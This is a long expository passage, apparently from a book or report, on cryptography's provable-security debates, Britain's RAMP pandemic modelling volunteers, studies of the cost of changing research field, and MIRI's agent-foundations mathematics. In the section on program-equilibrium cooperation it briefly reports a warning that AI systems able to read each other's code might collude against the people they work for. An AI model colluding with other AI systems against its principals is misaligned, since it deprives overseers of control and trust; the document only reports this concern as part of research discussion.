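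A reduction that loses little is called *tight*. A designer whose reduction is not tight can use longer keys, but in this example the key would have to grow from about 3,000 bits to more than 7,000, and signing would become much slower. Another option is to change the scheme. Bellare and his colleague Phillip Rogaway designed PSS, a signature method that mixes fresh random data into each signature and has a nearly tight reduction. Many designers ignore the loss because nobody has found an attack on the simpler signatures that exploits it.

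Ignoring the loss can be a mistake. Suppose about a million people (2²⁰) each use a different 80-bit secret key to tag the same message, so that the recipient can check who sent it. An attacker who collects all the tags can check each guessed key against all of them at once, and will find somebody's key after about 2⁶⁰ guesses instead of 2⁸⁰. The standard reduction from many users to one loses exactly this factor of 2²⁰. Alfred Menezes, one of the two critics, pointed this out with colleagues in 2011.

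### Making the theory usable

Much of the early theory had little effect on the systems people used. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls that at MIT in the 1980s "philosophy and beauty had primacy over utility". When he and Bellare left for IBM, their new colleagues asked about Kerberos, a system that lets computers on a network confirm who is using them. MIT had developed it without its theoretical cryptographers, and Rogaway had never heard of it. When he went back to tell one of its leading developers that it had no foundation, the developer apparently telephoned Rogaway's old supervisor to ask what kind of lunatic he had trained.

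Theorists usually proved what happens as keys grow without limit. Engineers with a cipher of fixed size could not easily tell from such a theorem how many messages they could safely send. Bellare and Rogaway began proving theorems with explicit numbers and applied them to the ciphers engineers already had.

One of their first subjects was the CBC-MAC, a standard way to compute tags with a cipher that works on blocks of n bits. With Joe Kilian, they proved that an attacker who sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long, can forge a tag with probability at most 2q²m²/2ⁿ, plus the chance of breaking the cipher itself. The AES cipher has 128-bit blocks, so after a billion one-kilobyte messages the first term is below 2⁻⁵⁵. The older DES cipher has 64-bit blocks, so for the same traffic the first term is above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

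The warning about DES was realistic. Bellare cites an attack by Preneel and Van Oorschot that breaks the CBC-MAC after about 2^(n/2) messages, or roughly four billion with DES. The proof shows, roughly, that no attack works much sooner unless it breaks the cipher itself, so engineers can work out when to change their keys.

### A standard with a faulty proof

Bellare and Rogaway's best-known encryption scheme, OAEP, appeared in 1994 and prepares a message before RSA is applied. The company that sold RSA adopted it after Daniel Bleichenbacher found an attack on the previous standard, which web browsers used. He used a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, in which the attacker learns something about a secret message by submitting other ciphertexts for decryption. According to Bellare, the company chose OAEP because of a proof that it resisted such attacks. Mastercard and Visa also included OAEP in a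 protocol for encrypting card numbers.

To encrypt a message x, the sender adds a row of zeros to it and picks a random string r. The sender then uses two hash functions, G and H, to compute

s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by the zeros) and t = H(s) ⊕ r,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The ciphertext is the result of applying RSA to s and t together. The recipient undoes the RSA step, recovers r from s and t, and then recovers the message. If the zeros are missing, the recipient rejects the ciphertext.

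In a security proof, the solver has to play the recipient without the secret key. Bellare and Rogaway argued that an attacker could hardly make a valid ciphertext without looking up G(r) and H(s). The solver could therefore find the message by trying everything the attacker had looked up, and reject the ciphertext if nothing matched.

In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup found an exception. The sender of the secret message has already looked up G(r), and an attacker may be able to use that value without looking it up. Suppose the message is 1011, followed by two zeros, and G(r) is 110101. Then s is 011001. The attacker changes the fourth bit of s to get 011101, and adjusts t so that r stays the same. When the recipient combines 011101 with G(r), the result is 101000. It ends in two zeros, so the recipient accepts it and returns the message 1010. The attacker then changes the fourth bit back to recover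 the secret message. But the solver would have rejected the same ciphertext, because it would have found no record of the attacker looking up G(r).

This breaks the proof, which must turn every successful attacker into a solver, because here the solver can learn s from the attacker's lookups but not t. It is not an attack on OAEP, because the attacker has to undo the RSA step to see s and t. Shoup also showed that no proof of the standard kind, which treats the attacker and the encryption function as black boxes, could close the gap for OAEP in general.

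RSA turned out to be safe with OAEP, in Shoup's words "essentially by accident, rather than by design". A solver that knows s has most of the number hidden by RSA and can use special properties of RSA to calculate the rest. Shoup showed this for a public power of 3. Others soon extended it to any public power, but their reduction is so loose that Shoup thought it gave little meaningful assurance for keys of ordinary length. He proposed a variant, OAEP+, with a complete proof and a tighter reduction.

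The gap went unnoticed for about six years, while the scheme became an industry standard. Codebreakers could not have exposed it by attacking the scheme, because the scheme itself was sound, so only another theorist reading the proof was likely to find it.

### The case against "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, who had helped bring elliptic curves into cryptography, and Alfred Menezes, another mathematician in the field, first posted *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2004. They used OAEP as one of several examples. They thought the phrase "proof of security" implied far more than the theorems showed, though they did not object to mathematical proofs as such. A reader might not notice that the reduction was too loose to guarantee anything for the key sizes used in practice, or that the model left out the most likely attack. In such cases they sometimes trusted experienced judgement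 over the formal result.

The section on inadequate definitions in their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, starts with side channels. In the usual models, an attacker sees only messages, ciphertexts and similar data. A real attacker can also measure how long a computer takes or how much electricity it uses, and may work out the key from that. Such an attack can succeed even when the system's security proof is correct and the assumption behind it is good.

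The dispute became bitter after Koblitz (2007) took it to the general readership of the American Mathematical Society's *Notices* in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*. According to Financial Cryptography's *The Uneasy Ride on the Cryptography Bandwaggon* (2007), he also criticised mathematicians, describing a "bandwagon effect" in which they distorted their grant proposals to appeal to funders such as the National Security Agency. A funder that wants to redirect mathematicians can easily end up paying for distorted proposals instead.

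Koblitz also told the story of MQV, a method Menezes had helped design for two people to agree on a key. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk of IBM published a modified version, HMQV, with a security proof. Unlike MQV, HMQV did not require an authority to check that each public key was valid, because the proof did not need the check. Menezes then found a gap in one of the proofs, and Krawczyk had to add a test to some variants.

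Neither side was neutral about MQV. Koblitz and Menezes concluded that designers who remove whatever a proof does not need may also remove protection against attacks outside the model. Krawczyk saw the same removal as a benefit, since a proof lets designers drop safety margins they had added only because they were unsure. Which side is right depends on how complete the model is, which the proof cannot establish.

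### The replies

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, had already replied to the first paper, calling its claims "utterly wrong". A bridge engineer can rely on experience of wind and traffic, but a designer of cryptography faces an attacker who looks for exactly the situation the designer failed to imagine. Goldreich therefore argues that the designer's intuition is a poor guide and that the attacker's is the one that counts. In his view, this makes rigorous analysis, which is useful in other subjects, indispensable in cryptography.

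Goldreich also answers the objection that, if every proof rests on an unproved assumption, we might as well assume that the system is secure. He replies that some assumptions are much easier to judge than others. His example is the *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When theorists first defined it, they did not know whether anyone could do this for a hard problem, and Goldreich thinks an uninformed person would still guess that it is impossible. But a reduction gives strong grounds for thinking it possible, by showing that such proofs exist for hard problems if some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, which most people find believable.

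Several cryptographers replied to Koblitz's second article in the *Notices*, in pieces titled *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*. Boaz Barak wrote that readers of any security proof should ask what exactly it states, whether its assumption is believable, and whether it is correct. Koblitz had found proofs that failed on one or more of these points, but Barak thought he had generalised from a few anecdotes. Goldreich added that a faulty proof is a reason to check proofs more carefully. They have the better argument on OAEP, because it took a more careful proof to find and repair the gap.

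Krawczyk argued that there can be no empirical evidence that a design is secure, because no measurement can show that an attack is impossible. That claim is too strong. Cryptographers believe that factoring is hard because able people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. Their failure is empirical evidence, though it can never be conclusive, and every security proof that assumes factoring is hard depends on it.

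The defenders gave different accounts of the theory's usefulness. Avi Wigderson wrote that theorists in the 1980s, working mostly from curiosity, laid the foundation for internet commerce. Bellare, who helped put the theory into practice, had written in 1999 that its effect on the systems in use had until recently been "disappointingly small". Both accounts can be true if the early work supplied ideas that others had to make usable. Bellare and Rogaway changed the techniques rather than distorting practical problems to fit them, which was Ackoff's complaint about operations researchers.

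The early theorists' definitions may have been their most useful contribution. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for an encryption system to hide a message. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and should be unable to guess which much better than by tossing a coin. Plain RSA does not meet this definition. With n = 55 and e = 3, the message 2 always becomes 8, so anyone who suspects the message is 2 can encrypt 2 and compare. Every public-key system that encrypts a message the same way each time has this weakness. Rogaway says practitioners silently absorbed the lesson that public-key encryption must include randomness.

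A good definition can also protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Bellare and Rogaway designed OAEP to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks in general, and it stopped the attack that Bleichenbacher published four years later.

The *Journal of Cryptology* published Koblitz and Menezes's first paper in 2007. Goldreich had objected to presenting it as ordinary research. In *Editor's Note*, Maurer (2007) introduced it as a "position paper", a new category for the journal. Maurer said that such papers must separate opinions from technical statements and not be offensive.

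### Testing by public attack

A security proof doesn't test the assumption it rests on, and the best available test is to invite everyone to attack that assumption. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for *post-quantum* encryption and signature methods, which should withstand quantum computers powerful enough to break RSA and elliptic curves. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round and published them all. Rival teams had a strong incentive to break one another's designs, and several designs were broken within weeks. In early 2022, in the last stage before NIST made its first choices, Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of a signature scheme called Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop.

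Another candidate, SIKE, was still under consideration that July. It used secret routes between elliptic curves, where each step is a map from one curve to another. Finding a route from its two ends seems to be very hard, but to agree on a key, users also had to publish where their routes sent certain points. SIKE's security proof assumed that finding the route was still hard even with this information. Cryptographers had studied the underlying method for eleven years and had found weaknesses only in variants of it.

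Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium showed that the route could be worked out from the published points. They used a theorem in pure mathematics that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. It describes when a map that starts from a pair of elliptic curves, treated as a single surface, ends at another pair. Such maps usually end at a different kind of surface. Castryck and Decru guessed part of the route and used the points to build such a map. The map ended at a pair of curves if the guess was right, and almost never did if it was wrong.

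They could therefore find the route a little at a time. In the smallest version of SIKE, one user's route has 137 steps, with about three choices at each. There are more than 10⁶⁵ complete routes, but an attacker who can check the steps separately needs only a few hundred tests. The first program took about an hour on a single processor core, and an improved one took about ten minutes. Breaking the largest version, which was meant to be far more secure, took less than a day.

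SIKE's proof relied on a false assumption, the second possibility on Barak's list. Nobody had found an error in the proof itself. David Jao, one of the inventors of the method, said afterwards that mathematicians had published much deep work that cryptographers did not understand well. A number theorist who knew Kani's theorem might have saved them years, if one had taken an interest in SIKE.

In August 2024 NIST issued its first three post-quantum standards, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. Two rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions), and the third relies only on hash functions. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for agreeing on keys in case someone finds a weakness in lattice-based methods. The three standards have security proofs too, but NIST evidently did not want to depend on a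 single assumption.

Researchers now use AI models to search for attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI say their recent discoveries do not affect the new standards, which have survived years of attack, mostly by people working without AI. If AI models are better than people at connecting a cipher with a theorem from another field, as Castryck and Decru did, that record is weaker evidence of security than it would have been in 2022.

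## The pandemic call of 2020 and the measured cost of changing field

SIKE's designers had years to consult a number theorist, but when the coronavirus reached Britain in early 2020, the government's advisers needed results within days. The country's epidemic modellers were already overstretched, so at the end of March the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked scientists from other fields to help. Its appeal, Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), drew far more offers than the modellers could use.

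### Choosing among the volunteers

Groups at several British universities modelled epidemics and advised the government through a committee called SPI-M, which reported to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Mike Cates, the physicist who chaired RAMP's steering committee, wrote for Trinity College Cambridge that these groups needed more skilled staff, new teams to check their predictions, and faster review of the large amount of new research.

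The Royal Society's *A call for assistance, addressed to the scientific modelling community* asked for people who were good at computer modelling but had no direct expertise in pandemics. It did not single out mathematicians. Some epidemic models simulate individuals who meet and infect one another, and researchers use similar models for traffic, financial markets and advertising. The survey of volunteers was open from 28 March to 2 April and received about 1,800 responses, according to *Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) initiative* (2020) by EPCC, a computing centre at the University of Edinburgh. Half the responses came from groups, so the number of volunteers was higher.

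The organisers gave priority to the existing groups. By 16 April they had found about 70 respondents whose skills matched urgent requests from SPI-M's members, according to the progress updates in the Royal Society's *Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic*. The members usually wanted someone who knew a less common programming language or particular software, and the organisers preferred people who could give much of their time. For new research, the organisers looked for teams that already worked together and either had experience with large models or were learning quickly.

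Whole departments, often in subjects far from epidemiology, offered to help with coding. The organisers accepted few of these offers at first because there were more departments than epidemic teams that could make good use of them. They asked everyone else to be patient, and suggested that anyone determined to work on the pandemic study recorded lectures and then join an online forum. They expected to need more people to sift the new research than to add to it.

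By mid-June at least 200 volunteers were working directly on research projects. *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative* (Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues, 2022), an account by the organisers, estimates that RAMP gave the existing groups more than 15 person-years of help. That equals about 45 people working full time, if all of it fell within the four months originally planned. Cates said in EPCC's *RAMP* (2022) that independent modelling projects received even more help.

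A field can absorb only a limited number of newcomers at once, because somebody has to explain the work to them and check what they do. Suppose a group of eight modellers takes on 16 volunteers, each of whom needs half a day of a modeller's time a week. The group gives up eight of its 40 working days each week, which may well be worthwhile. With 80 volunteers, it would have no time left for modelling. RAMP avoided this limit partly by finding tasks that needed little supervision and partly by setting up new teams.

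### From code testing to headteachers

Much of the work for the existing groups was adapting their programs and making them faster. Ackland and colleagues write that most of it did not require experience in epidemiology. Volunteers in Edinburgh also stress-tested CovidSim, the Imperial College model that was an important part of SPI-M's evidence. A team at University College London examined how much the model's predictions changed with its assumptions.

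People with only a few hours to spare could review papers. By August, members of the forum had discussed more than 250 papers and reports and passed about a tenth of them to a panel of experts. The panel considered about 60 nominations in all, some directly from the government, and commissioned reviews of more than 40. The organisers found it easy to get quick reviews during the emergency, although universities do not usually reward reviewing.

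The new teams built their own models. Volunteers at Cambridge wrote PyRoss, a program for *compartment models*, which divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how many people move between them each day. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 10 who are infected and 990 who are susceptible. Each infected person would infect 0.3 people a day if the whole town were susceptible. Since 99% of it is, there will be 10 × 0.3 × 0.99, or about 3, new infections that day. If a tenth of the infected recover each day, the number infected rises to about 12. If restrictions cut the 0.3 to 0.1, there will be about one new infection and one recovery, so the number infected will barely change.

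PyRoss can handle age groups and any number of disease stages, but its predictions still depend on rates like the 0.3, which modellers have to estimate from data. The organisers called access to patient data a "serious bottleneck", especially for newcomers. Some of it had to stay on secure computer systems, and each nation of the United Kingdom had its own. In May the organisers advised teams to test new models on data generated by other models until real data arrived. In August they reported that the new programs worked, but that problems with data had so far frustrated attempts to use them for policy. SPI-M's own members often had problems with data too.

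A team led by statisticians at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, together with a group of actuaries, did get detailed data. They used the records of more than 40,000 hospital patients to estimate how age, sex and conditions such as diabetes affected the risk of death.

Another team, which included the volcanologist Steve Sparks and the SPI-M modeller Ellen Brooks-Pollock, collected its own data by surveying primary-school headteachers. The team asked how much contact pupils had with one another and how reopening would change this, then estimated how many schools would have at least one infected person under three reopening plans. The simplest such calculation assumes that infections are independent. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a school with 100 people present has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, chance of having at least one case. With 300 people, the chance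 is about 26 per cent. The headteachers also reported that many schools were taking more precautions than the official guidelines required.

Some of the new teams became large enough to take on volunteers themselves. A consortium in Scotland brought together about 150 people, many of whom had modelled animal diseases. When it asked in May for help with displaying data, more than 20 specialists from 11 universities and two companies volunteered, according to *Visualization for epidemiological modelling*.

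### How much reached the government

The best evidence that volunteers influenced advice concerns those who joined existing groups. The organisers wrote in May that these volunteers had helped produce research reported to SAGE, and in June that the volunteer workforce had had a "material effect" on the ability of SPI-M and SAGE to give sound advice. The expert reviews also went to people advising the government. But the organisers were describing their own project, and they do not name any government decision that changed because of it.

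The established modellers influenced policy earlier and more directly. *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* identifies two studies whose results SAGE saw before the first national lockdown. Both estimated peak demand for hospital beds under various restrictions, and how long the restrictions would have to last. The lockdown began on 23 March, five days before RAMP opened its survey, so the volunteers could not have influenced the most important decision of that spring. It is hard to say how much even the experts' models changed that decision, because ministers could also see what was happening in Italian hospitals.

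Counting publications would give a misleading picture of who was useful. SPI-M's members were so busy reporting to the government that they had little time to write papers, and the Royal Society organisers noticed that newcomers could temporarily look more productive than the experts.

The Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, which hosts long research programmes in mathematics, ran an online programme on the pandemic with RAMP from May 2020. The institute usually takes about two years to prepare a programme, but it prepared this one within weeks. About 80 long-term participants discussed subjects such as contact tracing, on which they published recommendations. They also began work on *Key Questions for Modelling COVID-19 Exit Strategies* (2020), which describes itself as partly a contribution to RAMP. The programme brought newcomers and established modellers together, but neither the recommendations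 nor the paper shows that the government acted on the advice.

The volunteers' commitment ended in July 2020, and the organisers encouraged individual teams to apply for their own funding. By August the teams had submitted six bids totalling well over £4 million. A follow-up network started in January 2021. The Newton Gateway to Mathematics, which connects mathematicians with outside organisations, was still listing meetings on the pandemic in the spring and early summer of 2022.

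Ackland and colleagues concluded that Britain has thousands of experienced people who could start work within days of an emergency, if somebody can organise them fast enough. They admitted that many more people had volunteered than the existing groups could take in, and argued that institutions need a body such as the Royal Society to deal with volunteers on their behalf. RAMP showed that many scientists would volunteer without pay, but it is weaker evidence that epidemic modelling could have used thousands of them well.

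### The pivot penalty

Many of RAMP's volunteers used skills they already had on other people's projects. Producing one's own research on an unfamiliar subject is harder. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such work does, using about 26 million scientific papers published between 1970 and 2020 and a large set of American patents.

To measure how far a researcher has moved, they compare the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier papers. Suppose a mathematician's earlier papers cite a number theory journal 30 times and an algebra journal 40 times, and a new paper cites the algebra journal 3 times and an epidemiology journal 4 times. Each set of citations is a list of numbers, (30, 40, 0) and (0, 3, 4). The similarity of the lists is the sum of their matching products divided by the product of their lengths:

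(30 × 0 + 40 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (50 × 5) = 120/250 = 0.48.

The size of the move, called the *pivot*, is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as the researcher's earlier papers has a pivot of 0, and one that cites none of those journals has a pivot of 1.

Researchers' work tends to have less impact the further they move from their earlier topics. Hill and colleagues measured this *pivot penalty* by counting a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. In 2020, 7.4 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The penalty appears in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

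Some researchers may change subject because their old work is going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Others may move because they are unusually adaptable or have had a very promising idea, which would make it look less harmful. Hill and colleagues deal with part of this problem by comparing papers by the same person, but somebody might still change subject just when their ideas are running out. They therefore also look at researchers who had relied on other people's papers that journals later retracted. A retraction gives these researchers a reason to move that has little to do with their own ability, and their work still showed a penalty.

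The pandemic gave many researchers a reason to change field at the same time. Those who wrote about COVID-19 had typically moved unusually far from their earlier work. Their papers attracted many citations on average, but the further they had moved, the less impact their papers tended to have. This is better evidence than an ordinary comparison because researchers did not control the emergency, although they still chose whether to respond to it.

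Citations also do not measure practical value. A volunteer who doubled the speed of an SPI-M group's program might have received no citations, while a paper on a new epidemic model could receive hundreds without affecting any decision. The measure of distance can overstate how far mathematicians have moved, because they may cite entirely different journals when they apply their usual methods to a new problem. A client may still gain from hiring somebody whose work has less impact than before, if nobody else will do the job.

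Changing field may do less harm early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines people who applied for doctorates outside their previous discipline. After adjusting for other differences, applicants making a move of average size were roughly one percentage point less likely to be admitted. Those who enrolled were about 11 per cent less likely to graduate in any given period, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent. But how far they moved was not significantly related to how many papers they published early on or how often they were cited. Students who change subject have less specialised knowledge to leave behind, which may partly explain the contrast with the researchers Hill and colleagues studied.

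### The price of a small change

Funders can try to compensate researchers for changing field. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money this takes, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets aside money for calls on particular subjects. Myers looked at which scientists applied to 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009, each typically worth $2 million to $3 million.

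To measure how close each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, he used a method that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It scores two documents by the topics they share and gives more weight to rare topics. A shared topic that is 100 times rarer than another adds 100 times as much to the score, provided both are equally prominent in the text.

Scientists responded much more to a call's similarity to their work than to money. Being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a call affected the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Myers estimated that scientists would need about four times as much expected grant funding to be willing to change the direction of their work by one standard deviation. In a 2018 working paper,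 whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is not a large change. Myers's online appendix gives the example of scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. They might next test a vaccine against dengue, a related virus, in the same kind of monkey. Testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about one standard deviation less similar to their Zika work than the dengue project. Both projects are still vaccine trials in monkeys, so a move from number theory to epidemiology, or to AI safety, is surely much larger.

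Moving might nevertheless cost mathematicians less. Myers notes that a piece of biomedical laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas most mathematicians need little equipment. They would still have to learn a new subject and give up problems they enjoy, which his estimate also takes into account. NIH staff also told him that they used the calls to fill gaps in the research they funded. Scientists may have avoided some of those subjects because they found them unattractive, in which case it would take less money to attract them to a subject they liked.

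RAMP attracted its volunteers without paying them. They evidently wanted to help, many had time to spare during the lockdown, and the organisers asked for only four months. A funder who wants people to change their research for years cannot count on the same response. But Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which might more than make up for the extra cost of paying people to switch.

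### What Fields medallists do next

Some mathematicians change subject when they no longer need to prove themselves in the old one. In *Prizes and Productivity*, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians under 40, with similarly accomplished mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not the medal. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the medallists published fewer papers and became more likely to work on subjects unrelated to their earlier research.

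The US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Prizes and Productivity*, attributes about half of the fall in output to this greater willingness to try new subjects, because a paper in an unfamiliar field takes longer to prepare. The study's comparison is better than comparing medallists before and after the prize, since it allows for how productivity normally changes with age. But only a few dozen people had won the medal, and the judges might have chosen those who were already about to broaden their interests. Borjas and Doran also warn that other prizes may have different effects, partly because mathematicians receive this one so young.

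The study counted publications, so it cannot rule out that the medallists wrote fewer but more useful papers. Most of them moved to another part of mathematics rather than to an urgent practical problem, so Tsimerman's shift towards AI safety is a less familiar kind of move. If even medallists need extra time to write in a new field, a funder should not expect many papers from ordinary mathematicians in the first year or two after moving.

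## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attempt to turn alignment into mathematics

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley, California, tried to bring mathematicians into AI alignment by offering them problems they might enjoy for their own sake. MIRI was founded in 2000 but had spent several years mainly on public outreach. Its leaders now wanted to state parts of the alignment problem so precisely that a mathematician could start work on them at once. This was the earliest attempt to move mathematicians into AI safety, and it is the only one old enough to judge.

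### Philosophy problems and mathematics problems

In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) called a question a "philosophy problem" if it was still too confusing to state clearly, and a "math problem" once someone could do so. One philosophy problem was how to work out what people would want if they knew more. MIRI hoped to eventually turn all such problems into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done with questions about information.

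MIRI expected precisely stated problems to attract mathematicians whether or not they thought the problems mattered to society. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it online. The wartime chain of translators that Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup describe relied on the same expectation.

Thirty-five researchers attended the five workshops MIRI held in 2013. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, nine of them had doctorates in mathematics and only three held faculty posts. The workshops produced new results and two likely recruits, but less independent work followed than the director, Luke Muehlhauser, had hoped. Leading researchers often complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or took too much effort to understand.

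Muehlhauser also found that people's motives affected what they produced. In a conversation published by MIRI (2014), he told Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, that people had to ask how an AI would use an idea. Those who saw only "an interesting logic puzzle" could work all day on something closely related that had no value for safety. This undercut the plan to recruit mathematicians who did not share MIRI's concern. Muehlhauser still thought outsiders could do much of the research, but MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reports that newcomers found it hard to contribute at workshops. MIRI planned later workshops mostly for people who had followed the research for a long time.

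### The agent foundations agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed the problems MIRI wanted to solve. They chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would be risky to leave to AI systems. The solutions also had to help make AI safe rather than merely more capable. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because many people already worked on it.

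Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal method of following every possible continuation to its end and working backwards from the results. No computer could carry this out in full, but practical chess programs could be understood as approximations of it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone built a machine smarter than people.

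The analogy also shows how hard this was. Shannon knew the rules of chess and what counted as winning, but an AI in the real world has no such rulebook, and even the idea of a possible move is unclear. Suppose a program follows fixed instructions and has to choose between two actions. To compare them, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But its instructions already determine which it will take, so it has to reason about an action that cannot happen. Soares and Fallenstein listed how to make sense of such reasoning as one of their open problems.

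### Programs that cooperate by proof

The difficulty is easiest to see in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

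Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could safely cooperate with only exact copies of itself, but it would then reject a copy with one extra blank line. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

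Two FairBots cooperate when they play each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates", B mean "the second FairBot cooperates", and □X mean "the axioms prove X".

1. Each FairBot cooperates if the axioms prove that the other does, so □B implies A, and □A implies B. The axioms can prove this much from the code.
2. If the axioms prove "A and B", they prove each half separately. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. So □(A and B) implies (A and B), and the axioms can prove this too.
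3. *Löb's theorem* states that if the axioms prove "□X implies X", they also prove X. Taking "A and B" as X, the axioms prove that both FairBots cooperate.
4. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's discovery that consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency. Suppose the axioms prove "□X implies X" but do not prove X. Then adding "X is false" as a new axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged set proves that the original axioms do not prove X, since otherwise X would be true. It can then prove that adding "X is false" to the original axioms creates no contradiction, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

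The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, then both defect by the same argument.

Vladimir Slepnev had proved the FairBot result in an unpublished draft, and participants in a MIRI workshop developed it further in April 2013. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed a stricter program, PrudentBot, which defects against such a program but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

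A real program cannot search for proofs for ever, but in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length also cooperate, provided the limit is high enough. Levine reports that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer, but he lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. He also warns that AI systems able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for. FairBot must also be able to prove things about its opponent's behaviour, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

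### Prices for unproved statements

MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematical facts. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so standard probability theory requires equal confidence in both. But someone who has not calculated the digit should be less sure of it than of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats degrees of belief as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a belief of 30 per cent. A slow process keeps proving theorems, which settles some of the bets. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader with bounded risk can make unlimited profit from them. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the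 number of days. The bound on risk excludes traders who profit only by doubling their stakes after every loss.

For example, suppose that no efficient program can predict distant digits of π, and that the market charges 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit is a 7, however large n is. A trader who sells one share for each of 100 digits receives $30 and pays out about $10. The trader can repeat this forever at little risk by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, so the market is not a logical inductor. To be one, it would have to lower the price towards 10 cents.

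The paper also gives an algorithm that finds suitable prices. Roughly, it gives each of many possible traders a budget and combines their orders. Every day it sets prices at which the combined orders can make almost no profit. For example, if a trader buys below 10 cents and sells above it, in smaller amounts as the price gets closer to 10, the algorithm can set the price at exactly 10 cents, where that trader does nothing.

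Many other properties follow from this one condition. A logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical statements long before it can prove those statements, and its beliefs become consistent in the long run. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and the guarantees give little indication of how long its beliefs take to become accurate.

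### The outside review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had its own advisers and eight academics assess them. The advisers were Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Steinhardt. Two years earlier, Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser that he did not expect decision theory to matter for AI safety. One of the five results was logical induction, which became MIRI's best-known work, but MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept secret. None of the academics assessed it; only Christiano and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff did.

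Most reviewers thought the papers took real skill but were not impressed by them. The advisers judged the total output to be what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also doubted that solving the problems would do much for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work would probably not help if deep learning produced extremely powerful AI within 20 years. That now looks like the most important judgment in the review, because all the leading AI systems use deep learning.

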